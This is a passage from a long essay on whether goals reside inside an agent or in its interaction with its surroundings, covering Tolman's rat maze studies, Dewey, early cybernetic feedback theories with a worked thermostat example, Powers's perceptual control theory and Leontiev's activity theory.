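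Some experiments of the period support the view that a goal resides inside the agent. Maier and Schneirla (1964), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1935, describe a study in which M. H. Elliott ran thirsty rats through a maze once a day, with water at the end. On the tenth day he made them hungry instead and replaced the water with food. They did much worse than usual. The next day, still hungry, they ran as well as rats whose conditions had never changed. The hunger and the maze were the same on both days, but by the eleventh day the rats had found food there once. Maier and Schneirla conclude that the rats were responding to a memory of the reward, since they could not perceive it along the way.

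Tolman and C. H. Honzik studied the same question by withholding the reward. They ran four groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. Rats that never found food there barely improved, while rats that always found it made fewer and fewer errors. A further group found nothing for ten days, then began to find food on the eleventh. These rats soon did as well as the ones that had always had food, and then slightly better. Maier and Schneirla infer that they had been learning the maze while they wandered about in it. Finding food at the end made it their destination, as the origin reading would predict; hunger and knowledge of the layout had not been enough. But once they had found the food, the difference between them and rats that had never been fed there was inside the animals.

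### The same food by opposite turns

Tolman's critics, especially Hull, thought that a rat in a maze learns a chain of movements, each triggered by a stimulus. Tolman placed the animal's own expectations between the stimulus and the response, a revision that Leontiev later thought inadequate. The clearest test of the two theories came in 1946, after Dewey and Tolman had published their main books, when Tolman, Ritchie and D. Kalish kept the food in one place but varied the movements the rats had to make to reach it.

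*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the design. Each rat started some runs from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and others from the south. For the "place" group, the food was always in the same side arm, so a rat had to turn left from one start and right from the other. For the "response" group, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn was always correct. If rats learn movements, the response group should have had the easier task. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that every rat in the place group met the experimenters' criterion for learning, ten runs in a row without an error, but only three of the eight rats in the response group did so within 72 trials.

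So rats can learn to reach one destination by opposite movements more easily than they learn to repeat one movement, which is good evidence of plasticity. It is less clear what the destination was. H. C. Blodgett and colleagues objected in 1949 that a rat in the place group could succeed by always heading in the same compass direction, whichever arm it started from. When they shifted the whole maze sideways between trials, so that a rat had to head east from one position and west from the other to reach the same spot in the room, the rats made more errors than in any other condition. In a later study of this kind that Whyte reports, most rats never learned to reach the spot, though rats did learn when the experimenters rotated the maze instead of sliding it. Whyte found the same contrast with rats that had to swim to a hidden platform.

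This doesn't support the observer view, even though "going to that place" and "going east" both described the behaviour in 1946. The two descriptions make different predictions once someone moves the maze, and the rats then did much worse at one than at the other. The animals' behaviour therefore decided between the descriptions, as with the zebrafish larva and the dot on a screen.

The amount of training also matters. Whyte describes a 1996 experiment in which rats learned to turn one way for food from a single starting arm. After 28 trials, most rats released from the opposite arm still went to where the food had been, which meant reversing the turn. After another 28 trials, most made the practised turn and ended up in the wrong arm. Goodman concludes from decades of such work that either learning the place or learning the turn can dominate, depending on the amount of training, what the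 animal can see and how aroused it is. Dewey had similarly warned in *Education as Conservative and Progressive*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), that automatic skill becomes disastrous when the environment changes. The overtrained rat was presumably as hungry as it had been a few days earlier, but by the test of plasticity it was less clearly pursuing the food.

None of this settles whether the rat's goal is in its head. Both groups in 1946 were after food and differed only in what they had to learn to get it. In 1948 Tolman wrote that rats acquire "cognitive maps" of their surroundings. Many readers have taken him to mean inner representations, which would put at least the destination inside the animal. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this interpretation projects later psychology onto Tolman. Whatever Tolman meant, a defender of the internal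 view can accept every result from his mazes.

### Whether an end-in-view stays inside

The same defender can accept much of Dewey. Suppose two people have worked out identical plans for a house with equal care, and overnight a fraud empties the bank account of one of them. Until she hears about it, it would be odd to say her purpose has changed. She goes to the same meetings and orders the same bricks. In terms of the substitution test, we have changed her surroundings but not her, and she pursues the same end. Her purpose changes when she finds out, through an exchange with her surroundings, but between such exchanges it seems to stay with her. If she has also put the plan on paper, it is in a lasting object, like the purpose in Hegel's plough.

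Dewey would reply that a plan is an end-in-view only because it guides action, and that otherwise it is a daydream. That distinction is fair, but the defrauded builder is not daydreaming, since she has taken all the same steps as the other builder and is just as ready to go on. Her purpose differs from a wish because of her past dealings with the world and her present readiness to act, and that readiness is a state of hers.

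Dewey sometimes went further. In *Education as Conservative and Progressive*, he says that his idea of education "identifies the end (the result) and the process", and that this is self-contradictory only verbally. Equating the two makes sense for learning, where the point of one experience may be to make later experience richer, but not for house-building, where the builder could do everything right and still have no house.

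Dewey's case is stronger on where a goal comes from and what it is about. A child sees the candle as a toy or a danger because of what happened when the child reached for bright things in the past, and could hardly have intended to avoid it before any such reaching. Some fears are inborn, however, so the argument covers only the goals that an agent learns.

### What a revision answers to

Anyone who says that purposes change during action faces a further difficulty. The builder who gives up the marshy plot for a smaller house on higher ground must judge the new plan better by some standard, perhaps that it will keep the family dry for the money available. If that standard was fixed beforehand, it was the real purpose, and only the plan changed. If the standard can also be revised, the builder needs another standard for revising it, and so on without end.

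Dewey considered this regress in *Theory of Valuation* and answered that people form ends because something is wrong, and that the problem determines what a solution has to do. In his example, a doctor finds out what the trouble is and looks for a treatment that will remove it, rather than measuring the patient against an idea of perfect health. The general idea of health comes from many such cases. A pragmatist can add that we can question any standard as long as we keep others in place while we do, just as sailors can replace a ship's planks at sea if they do it a few at a time.

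This stops the regress, but only if something already counts as trouble. The child can learn that some bright things are safe and others burn, but does not learn from candles that burning is bad. McDougall would say that instinct accounts for that. Dewey instead located the trouble in the situation and not just in the agent. In his *Logic* (1938), he insisted that when we are in doubt for good reason, the situation itself is doubtful. Hunger would then be a condition of an animal and its food supply together.

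The drug given to starved zebrafish larvae made them act much as if they had eaten. If trouble is whatever the animal's own signals register, the drug removed some of it, and the standard is an inner state, as the internal view holds. If trouble is the actual shortage of food, the trouble remained, and the standard is what the larva needs to stay alive. Dewey's remarks about situations commit him to the second reading. But the larva needed food before it had hunted anything, so at least this standard does not come from the hunting.

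## Purpose as feedback, and the objections to it, 1943 to 1973

Engineers built simple standards into machines long before Dewey asked what makes a situation count as trouble. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, begins with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. To make a water clock run evenly, he had to keep the water in one vessel at a constant level. Much as in a modern toilet cistern, a float dropped with the water level and opened a valve, then shut it when the water had risen far enough. James Watt's governor of 1788 likewise kept a steam engine's speed steady. Both devices rely on negative feedback, which uses the gap between the present state and a target to reduce that gap.

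In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour in animals, people and machines works by feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to the war, when Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the idea helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

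### Torpedoes, clocks and guns

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside how the object works inside. Any change in an object relative to its surroundings counts as behaviour. The behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone and a soaring bird are both passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random if not. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. For a torpedo that homes in on a ship, the final condition is hitting the ship.

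Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purposes and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A homing torpedo differs from both because seeking a target is part of how it works, and they called such machines "intrinsically purposeful". Hegel would have objected that the torpedo, like his house and his clock, serves an end imposed from outside. But Rosenblueth and colleagues used "intrinsically" to describe how the machine operates, regardless of whose end it serves.

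Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that a purposeful thing needs signals from its goal at some time. A frog has to see a fly before striking at it, but strikes too fast for anything it sees on the way to alter the movement. The torpedo keeps receiving signals and correcting its course. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that is continuously corrected in this way, which would include the zebrafish larva's approach to a paramecium. They then ranked such behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows whatever it reacts to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

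Rosenblueth and colleagues also had a medical reason for treating bodies and machines alike. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too far the other way, and swing more and more widely until it misses. In much the same way, when a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This is good evidence that people use feedback to carry out a purpose, but weaker evidence that having a purpose consists in feedback, since the patient who spills the water still wanted to drink it.

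### Interpretation or physiological fact

The words "may be interpreted" in this definition sound like the observer view, but Rosenblueth and colleagues soon added that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". When we decide to drink a glass of water, they argued, we select the purpose and not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. Stimulating the motor areas of the brain produces the contractions without the purpose. This sounds like the internal view, which is odd in a paper whose method ignores the inside of the object.

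Later writers classify the paper differently. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, includes it among theories that base goal-directedness on patterns of behaviour. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe it as one of the first attempts to identify goal-directed behaviour by its internal mechanism. We could reconcile the two statements by saying that observers interpret behaviour as purposeful, and are right when a feedback mechanism produces it. Purpose would then depend on the mechanism, and we would have to look inside a thing to check whether it has one.

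The definition of a goal also gives some support to the claim that goals reside in the activity between agent and surroundings. It makes a torpedo's goal a relation between the torpedo and a ship, which the torpedo cannot have by itself. The requirement that signals come from the goal ties purpose even more closely to the surroundings.

### A room, a dial and a heater

A little algebra makes it easier to see what feedback needs from each side. Let p be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, and let o be the amount of heating. The room would be at temperature d if the heating were off, and k is the number of degrees by which each unit of heating warms it. So

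p = ko + d.

The controller compares the room with a reference value r, the setting on its dial, and heats in proportion to the shortfall:

o = G(r − p).

G is the gain, which measures how strongly the controller responds. The heating affects the temperature, and the temperature affects the heating, so both equations have to hold together. Putting the second into the first gives p = kG(r − p) + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

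p = (kGr + d) / (1 + kG).

Suppose the dial is at 20, k is 1 and G is 99. If the unheated room would be at 5 degrees, the room settles at (1980 + 5)/100, or 19.85 degrees, with 14.85 units of heating. If the unheated room would be at −5 degrees, it settles at 19.75 degrees with 24.75 units. Colder weather that would cool an unheated room by ten degrees therefore cools this one by a tenth of a degree. The controller measures only the small remaining gap between the room and the dial, not the weather.

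If someone turns the dial down to 18 on the milder day, the room settles at 17.87 degrees, and the system holds that temperature just as well. By the substitution test, this result favours the internal view, because the end depends on the setting and hardly at all on the weather.

If the dial stays at 20 but the pipes now carry all the heat out of the building, k is zero. The controller calls for 1,485 units of heating, far more than any ordinary boiler could supply, but the setting has no effect on the room, which stays at 5 degrees.

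Suppose instead that an electrician has wired a heating and cooling unit backwards, so that k is −1 and every call for heat cools the room. The formula gives about 20.15 degrees, close to the dial setting, but any small disturbance drives the room away from that temperature. At 19 degrees the controller calls for heat, the unit cools the room, and the controller calls for still more heat. Just above 20.15 degrees the opposite happens, and the room keeps getting hotter. Either way, the temperature moves away from the dial setting until the machinery reaches its limit.

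A setting inside the controller therefore brings about an end only if it is connected to the room in a way that works in the right direction. But this doesn't establish the constitution reading, on which having a goal consists in the exchange. Diverting the heat disables the system, much as darkness disables a hunting fish. Reversing the unit doesn't give it a new goal, because once it is running at full power, the room again warms and cools with the weather. A defender of the internal view can say that the system still has the goal of 20 degrees and is failing badly.

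The reversed unit makes it harder to say what the dial setting represents. Turning the dial up makes the room colder, so "20" no longer obviously specifies a warm room. The mark means a temperature only because of how the dial, thermometer and heater work together, and someone could have printed any other number there.

### Sommerhoff's match between response and circumstance

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff defined purpose, which he called "directive correlation", without mentioning dials or inner settings. Simon's *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) lists him with the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, who also tried to analyse "purpose" and "goal-direction" without using such words.

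A plane's course when an anti-aircraft crew first sights it affects both where the crew points the gun and where the plane will be when the shell arrives. If the plane had been on a different course, both would have been different, and the shell would still have hit. If the gun had been aimed for one course while the plane was on another, the shell would have missed.

In general terms, R is the response, E is the circumstances at the same moment, and G is the later outcome (here an event, not the gain of the heater). R and E are directively correlated with respect to G if they meet two requirements. First, some earlier condition could have taken a range of other values, each of which would have changed both R and E. Second, the resulting pairs would all have led to G, while mismatched pairs, with R from one value and E from another, would not. Sommerhoff called the earlier condition the coenetic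 variable, from a Greek word for "common", because it is a common cause of R and E.

The heated room fits this definition. The system supplies 14.85 units of heating when the disturbance is 5, and 24.75 when it is −5. If the two amounts were swapped, the room would end up at 29.75 degrees on the milder day and 9.85 on the colder one. The right amount of heating depends on the weather, so the purpose is in how the two vary together.

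This is probably the closest anyone in the period came to a precise version of the constitution reading. As Tugby points out, it also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, so one successful shot doesn't establish it. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked on the idea for years. The index to his journal, ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, lists entries from 1958 to 1963 in which he rewrote the definition in set theory and algebra and tried to derive it from simple equilibrium.

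The definition has a weakness, which is that it is symmetrical. If the gun's aim is directively correlated with the plane's position, then the plane's position is also directively correlated with the gun's aim, but nobody thinks the plane is trying to get hit. The definition can identify a purposeful arrangement, but not whose purpose it is. To find that out, we have to ask which side would adjust if the other changed.

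Systems that return to equilibrium pose another problem. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. A pendulum pushed from any side comes back to the same place, its attractor in later terminology, but few people would call that a goal. Nagel's solution, as Lee and McShea report it, was to require a mechanism with several parts that respond to one another, which a ball rolling in a bowl does not have. He also required the parts to be independent. If Watt's governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can take any position whatever the engine's speed, but a pendulum's displacement can't be disconnected from the force that pulls it back. Nagel's conditions exclude the pendulum, but they do so by considering what the system is made of, so the relation between response and circumstances is no longer enough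 to identify goal-directedness.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly everything in the original classification. He observed that it defined behaviour so broadly that a perfectly still object would be behaving if the things around it moved. He also complained that it used "correlation" to define a goal without defining "correlation" itself. In its ordinary sense, the word means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. A clock whose spring runs down at midnight would then end in a definite correlation with midnight, so stopping at midnight would be its goal.

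Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. A homing torpedo reaches a ship, explodes and sends fragments to the sea bed. He might say that we call reaching the ship its goal because we know what navies use torpedoes for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the earlier paper. Their best example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked whether our analysis of the car's behaviour would differ in any important way if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a driver.

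The example answers much of the worry about human purposes. If the man dodges behind a tree and the car swerves after him, and does so again when he doubles back, a witness can tell what the car is pursuing without knowing who built it. The designer's intention does not determine the machine's purpose either. Tugby reports another of their examples, a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people although its designer intended nothing of the kind. Wiener warned of a similar danger in 1960, when he wrote about the purposes people put into machines. The witness can also rule out the clock as a case of purpose, since it would not speed up or slow down to stop at midnight if someone had wound it differently.

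Rosenblueth and Wiener counted even very simple things as purposeful, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. This is consistent, since a compass needle returns to north after a knock, but it suggests that they had described something much more common than what we ordinarily mean by purpose.

In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have explained what he meant by purpose, and proposed an account based on an agent's desires and beliefs. He added that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. He also raised the case of an agent whose goal does not exist, which the example of the pursuing car does not help to explain.

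### Looking for what is not there

Israel Scheffler developed this objection in 1959. His examples, according to Lee and McShea, were people searching for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. An alchemist may spend decades trying one method after another to find the stone. But the stone doesn't exist, so it cannot send signals to correct his course, and he will never reach a final correlation with it. If purpose required signals from the goal, the alchemist would have no purpose, which is plainly false.

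The best argument for the internal view is that people can look for things that aren't there. Suppose two people search the same drawer, one for a key and the other for a ring, and it contains neither. They may lift the same papers in the same order, yet they are looking for different things, and the only present difference is in the searchers. If we could swap their intentions and change nothing else, we would swap what each was looking for. But if the ring had been in the drawer until an hour ago, its removal would make no difference to the search as long as nobody noticed.

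The alchemist's goal is also more specific than whatever the blue light set off in the zebrafish larva. The defrauded house-builder still had bricks and a plot to deal with, but the alchemist has never had contact with what he is looking for.

Scheffler also described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse comes. We would say it is waiting for a mouse, but it would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and the crouching by itself fits either goal. When a search fails, an observer doesn't see the outcome that would normally show what the search was for.

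One reply is that the cat is waiting for a mouse if it would persistently pursue one that appeared. Tugby thinks this is the best hope for a purely behavioural account of goals, but finds that the test can miss a goal the cat has and attribute one it lacks. Suppose the owner would put down some salmon just as a mouse appeared, and the cat prefers salmon. The cat would then ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. It would also go after cream if some appeared, without having been waiting for it.

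We could add "provided that the cat's goal does not change", but that uses the word we were trying to explain. Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" is no better if it only means that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. Tugby notes that philosophers met the same problems when they tried to define fragility as what a glass would do if someone struck it. Many of them concluded that fragility is a real property of the glass, which explains the facts about how the glass would behave but does not consist in them. Tugby suggests exploring the same idea for goal-directedness.

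These counterexamples defeat a definition, but hypothetical facts can still be evidence. To find out what the cat is waiting for, someone can let out a mouse, with no salmon nearby, and see how the cat responds. This method is less useful with the alchemist, because nobody can put a philosopher's stone in front of him, and it is hard to say what would count as doing so.

Another reply is that a search has plenty of feedback even if its object is missing. Lee and McShea mention someone groping along a wall for a light switch in the dark, and treat the shape of the wall as the outside structure that directs the hand. If there is no switch, the wall still guides the hand, and the searcher still knows which parts remain to be felt. This explains well how the search proceeds, but it explains less well what the search is for, since the same wall would guide someone feeling for a picture hook.

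A supporter of the interaction claim might do better to appeal to the searcher's past interactions. Someone looking for a lost ring has usually worn it, and even someone seeking the Grail has heard stories about it and handled cups. The content of a goal may well depend on such experiences. But that is the origin reading, or a historical version of the content reading, and both are compatible with the goal now being inside the searcher. The constitution reading is defensible only in a weaker form, on which having a goal requires some exchange with the surroundings but not necessarily with the thing sought.

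Some later defenders of the feedback theory, including Frederick Adams in 1979, no longer required signals from the goal. On their view, a system compares its situation with an internal representation of the goal. This accounts for the alchemist by placing the goal inside the agent. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems do not literally represent anything, which is a fair objection in the case of a thermostat.

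### Powers and the controlled variable

William Powers, who had trained in physics and engineering, had already found a less demanding way to put the goal inside the agent. He published a feedback theory of behaviour with Robert Clark and Robert McFarland in 1960, and a book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, in 1973. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains how he altered Wiener's diagrams, which showed the reference value as an input from outside. A thermostat or a car's cruise control gets its reference value this way, but a human driver does not. The driver may see a speed limit and ignore it, or slow down just to annoy a passenger, so Powers placed the source of the reference value inside the organism.

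This change resolves the problem of the missing goal-object. A heating system set to 20 degrees compares signals from the room with its setting. It needs no signal from the goal itself, so it can do this even if the room has never been at 20 degrees. The phrase "signals from the goal" had conflated what an agent senses with the standard it applies. The two are easy to conflate in the case of a torpedo because the ship seems to supply both. In Powers's terms, the alchemist compares everything he makes with a standard that nothing meets.

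Powers also argued that a control system controls what it senses rather than what it does. Cruise control holds the speedometer reading steady by constantly varying the fuel. We can therefore predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will use, since that depends on hills and headwinds.

Powers devised the test for the controlled variable to find out what an organism is controlling. The experimenter guesses at a variable, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing resisted, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, the experimenter checks whether the organism's actions are cancelling the disturbance, and whether control fails when the organism can no longer sense the variable. In the foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers from 1960 onward, Richard Marken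 calls the test a new research method for psychology.

The heated room passes the test at first. The change in the weather should have cooled it by ten degrees, but it cooled by only a tenth of a degree. Now suppose someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat on the milder day, which would by itself warm the sensor by 3 degrees and the rest of the room hardly at all. The heating falls until the sensor is at 19.88 degrees and the room is at 16.88. The lamp has raised the sensor's temperature by only 0.03 degrees but lowered the room's by 2.97. So the controlled variable was the temperature at the sensor, and the room stayed warm only because its temperature usually matches the sensor's.

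The test thus answers Taylor's question about which final condition is the goal. The goal is the condition that the system defends, and the rest are side effects. The method is also a clear case in which the evidence reading of the interaction claim is true while the constitution reading may be false. An experimenter has to disturb the surroundings to discover the goal, but on Powers's theory the experiment reveals a setting inside the system.

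The lamp example can also support the opposing view. Nobody touched the dial, but after the surroundings changed, the system held the room steady at a new temperature. If the goal is a warm room, then by the substitution test the surroundings changed it. Powers would reply that the goal is a sensor reading, which stayed the same. Which description we choose depends partly on whether we are interested in the controller or in the people who live with it.

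Powers's inner setting is also harder to isolate than it looks in the diagrams. Warming the sensor by 3 degrees has the same effect on the heating as turning the dial down by 3, because the controller responds only to the difference between the sensor reading and the dial setting. From outside, nobody could tell whether the system's goal or its perception had changed. The drug that made starved zebrafish larvae respond like fed ones raises the same question, since it could have altered a setting or made the larvae register themselves as fed. A toilet cistern has no separate signal for the reference value. The position of the float on its arm determines the water level, and we call that position "the setting".

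The test is also limited to goals that the system can reach, because it detects a goal by the system's success in holding something steady. An experimenter could show that the alchemist controls the heat of his furnace, but not that he does so to make the philosopher's stone. The test therefore cannot find goals that nothing outside the system satisfies, although Powers's theory allows for them.

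The theory also has to explain where reference values come from. Powers proposed a hierarchy in which higher control systems set the reference values of lower ones. A driver's wish to arrive by noon sets a target speed, which in turn determines how hard the driver presses the pedal. The reference values at the top of the hierarchy cannot come from a higher aim. Evolution may have supplied them, which might explain why a larva hunts at five days old, but not how a person comes to want a house on one particular plot.

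## Need, object and motive in Soviet activity theory

A. N. Leontiev thought psychologists would keep failing to explain how people come to want new things as long as they looked for the source of goals in the agent's inner states. In his view, people and animals get their goals from the objects they deal with, and a motive is itself an object. In the 1920s Leontiev worked with Lev Vygotsky, who studied how people think with tools and words they adopt from others. From the 1930s on, Leontiev developed his own approach, activity theory.

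### Footprints in soft ground

In *The Problem of Activity and Psychology*, a chapter of his book *Activity, Consciousness, and Personality*, Leontiev complained that most psychologists worked with a two-term scheme, in which something affects the senses and the subject responds. Behaviourists wrote this as S → R, for stimulus and response, but he found the same scheme in nineteenth-century research on sensation. This scheme leaves out what the subject does to come into contact with things. To find out how springy something is, a person has to press it, and how far it gives depends on the thing. Leontiev therefore put a middle term, the subject's activity, between subject and object.

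Tolman had put the animal's inner states between stimulus and response. Leontiev thought this added nothing new in principle, because even lifeless things respond according to their condition. Damp soil takes a clearer footprint than hard soil, just as a hungry animal reacts to food that a fed one ignores. In *Problems in the Psychology of Activity*, Leontiev's colleague Zaporozhets (2002) illustrates the same point with fire, which melts iron but burns wood.

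This objection is a little unfair to Tolman. Unlike soil, a rat that runs a maze and finds food at the end learns to expect food there. The objection works better against states such as hunger than against expectations, which already have an object.

Feedback looks more promising, because it includes the effect of an agent's movements on what the agent senses. Leontiev agreed that all activity is circular, and pointed out that the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein had described such loops in human movement before cybernetics existed. But he thought a returning signal was still just another outside influence on the subject. He emphasized instead that the subject has to fit its movements to the object, as an animal walking along a fence follows the fence's shape. He also thought that cybernetic concepts, which apply equally to living and lifeless systems, leave out motivation and how goals form.

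The last complaint is the fairest, because the equations for the heated room work for any thermostat setting and do not explain why anybody chose 20 degrees. The fence is a weaker example, because a feedback theorist can treat it as part of the surroundings.

### From hunger to food

Leontiev begins his account of goals by distinguishing two meanings of "need". It can mean a lack in the body, such as a shortage of food, or whatever directs an animal's behaviour toward something in its surroundings. He held that a lack cannot direct behaviour, and quoted the nineteenth-century physiologist Ivan Sechenov, who wrote that hunger can get an animal to its feet and make its hunt more or less eager, but does not determine which way the hunt goes. Like Dewey's impulse, a lack by itself produces only restlessness and undirected searching.

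The search changes when the animal comes upon something that satisfies the need. Leontiev calls this the meeting of need and object. From then on the need has a content, which comes from the surrounding world, and can direct what the animal does. Leontiev calls the object the motive once the animal perceives or imagines it as satisfying the need. In his sense, a hungry thief's motive for stealing a loaf is the loaf itself, rather than hunger, as we would normally say.

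People also make the objects that satisfy their needs, and Leontiev concluded that in doing so they make the needs themselves. In *Activity and Personality*, he quotes Marx's remark that hunger satisfied by cooked meat, eaten with a knife and fork, is a different hunger from one satisfied by tearing at raw meat. One objection is that a starving man will eat anything, and so seems to have the same need as an animal. Leontiev replied that starvation can reduce a man to an animal condition, but that this shows nothing about human needs. His reply dismisses the objection too quickly. If a man who has only ever eaten cooked meat will eat it raw when he is desperate, his lack of food can direct him to more things than his past meals would suggest.

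Sechenov's remark is not quite true of zebrafish larvae either. Hunger affected which dots they preferred as well as how eagerly they swam, although they would have had nothing to approach without the dots.

### Evidence for the meeting

Leontiev calls the meeting of a need with its object "an extraordinary act" and says that Darwin, Pavlov, the Georgian psychologist Dmitri Uznadze and the ethologists, who study the natural behaviour of animals, had all recognised it. He does not describe their findings in the chapter, though some are easy to guess.

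The ethologists' best example is imprinting, which Konrad Lorenz made famous in the 1930s. Newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving thing they see. This is normally their mother, but goslings that saw Lorenz first followed him. This is a clear result by the substitution test, because the experimenter changes only what the bird meets in its first hours, and the bird then pursues a different end just as competently. Goslings hatch with a tendency to follow, but whom they follow depends on what they meet.

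However, the bird already has some preferences before it imprints. Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found in the 1980s that chicks raised in the dark could prefer a stuffed hen to a box, though they had never seen either. Once a gosling has imprinted on someone, it calls and searches when that person is out of sight, so the preference now seems to be in the gosling.

A finding from Pavlov's laboratory comes closer to Leontiev's claim. I. S. Tsitovich raised puppies on milk alone and found that they did not salivate at the sight or smell of meat until they had eaten some. The puppies had presumably been hungry many times, so hunger and the smell of meat together were not enough to make meat attractive. Salivation is a reasonable sign of what an animal treats as food, although it is not the same as searching for food.

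Uznadze studied "set", an unconscious readiness to perceive or act in a certain way. In his best-known experiment, people repeatedly took a larger ball in one hand and a smaller ball in the other, and then took two equal balls. Most felt a difference, and usually judged the ball in the hand that had held the larger one to be smaller. Uznadze thought that a set arises when a need meets a situation that can satisfy it, and Leontiev took this idea from him. But the experimenters varied only the balls, while the participants' need, presumably to do what the experimenter had asked, stayed the same. So the illusion is good evidence that dealing with objects leaves a lasting readiness in a person, but it doesn't show that a need has no direction before it meets an object.

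### What a need settles in advance

A hungry animal cannot come to seek just any object. Puppies that come across gravel, for example, do not start looking for it. If only some things can satisfy a need, it seems that the need was for those things all along, and that the animal merely discovers which they are when it encounters them. A defender of the internal view would say that the goal was already inside the animal in outline.

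Leontiev has a reasonable reply, that what would satisfy a need is different from what an animal is looking for. A puppy's body determines that meat will nourish it and gravel will not, but the smell of meat does not attract the puppy until it has eaten some. Leontiev expressed this by saying that a need "does not know" its object before it is first satisfied.

Inborn behaviour is harder for Leontiev to explain. In *The Development of Mind*, he describes a spider that rushes at anything vibrating, even a tuning fork. He says vibration has come to mean food for the spider because insects caught in a web make it vibrate. But a young spider presumably does not have to learn this, just as a zebrafish larva does not have to learn to hunt. If the spider's need has direction before its first meal, that need can only have met its object in the lives of the spider's ancestors.

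The tuning fork also shows that "object" can mean either what directs an animal's behaviour or what satisfies its need. The fork directs the spider's behaviour but cannot feed it. Leontiev partly acknowledged this distinction when he wrote that a thing's nourishing properties are hidden behind surface properties, which an animal has to deal with first. An animal guided by the surface properties benefits only if the nourishing ones are also present.

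What happens when a need meets its object remains largely unexplained. If eating meat changes what a puppy seeks, something in the puppy has to register that the meat was good. Emotions might do this, since Leontiev held that they signal how far an action has succeeded in serving a motive. But then an inner standard that existed before the need met its object helps decide which objects become motives.

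In *The Evolution of the Psyche*, Maidansky (2021) keeps Leontiev's definition of the motive as the object of a need but adds desire, a state of the acting body that orients the animal and turns into pleasure or displeasure as the activity succeeds or fails. This addition makes it easier to see how an object could come to matter to an animal. It also means accepting that the animal brings more than a lack to its encounter with the object.

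### The beater who drives his food away

According to Leontiev, an animal's behaviour is always aimed at the same thing that prompts it. An animal that turns away from bait to get round an obstacle is still after the bait. Human beings can separate the two, as a beater does in his example of a prehistoric hunt. The beater needs food, or perhaps clothing, but he frightens the herd away from himself, toward other hunters waiting in ambush, and then his part is over. If he were alone, this would make him less likely to eat. He eats because the others kill the animals and give him a share.

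Leontiev used this example to distinguish activities from actions, and elsewhere he added operations as a third level. The hunt is the beater's activity, and its motive is food. Frightening the herd is an action, which has a conscious goal. He carries it out through operations, which depend on the conditions, perhaps shouting in a wood or waving a torch on open ground. If the conditions change but the goal stays the same, only the operations change, a property also called plasticity.

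The activity exists only in its actions, and without them there would be no hunt. But the same action can belong to different activities. A farmer, for example, might frighten the same herd to protect a crop.

An action can become an operation. A learner driver changes gear as an action, thinking about the lever, while an experienced driver does it as part of slowing down and hardly notices. Zaporozhets objected that Leontiev was using two criteria, identifying actions by the object they are directed toward, whatever the person is thinking, but operations by whether they have become automatic and dropped out of awareness. The objection is fair, though it barely weakens the example of the beater.

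Leontiev says the beater's relation to the other hunters connects frightening a herd with eating. If the hunters didn't share the kill, the same shouting would leave the beater hungry, so whether his action serves its motive depends on other people. But if the men in ambush had gone home without his knowing, he would still drive the herd toward where he thought they were. His goal would be the same, though his chances would be worse. Leontiev allowed for this by requiring that the beater himself understand the link between his action and the kill.

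Leontiev thought that only human beings could act like this. Christophe Boesch has since described chimpanzees in Ivory Coast that drive monkeys toward other chimpanzees waiting ahead and then share the meat. Researchers disagree about whether each chimpanzee is playing a part in a common plan or just taking the best position still open.

### How a goal becomes a motive

In *A Contribution to the Theory of the Development of the Child's Psyche* (1945), Leontiev imagines a student reading a history book for an exam when a friend tells him he does not need it. If the student puts the book down at once, his motive was to pass the exam, and the reading was only an action. If he reads on, or stops with regret, the content of the book was itself a motive.

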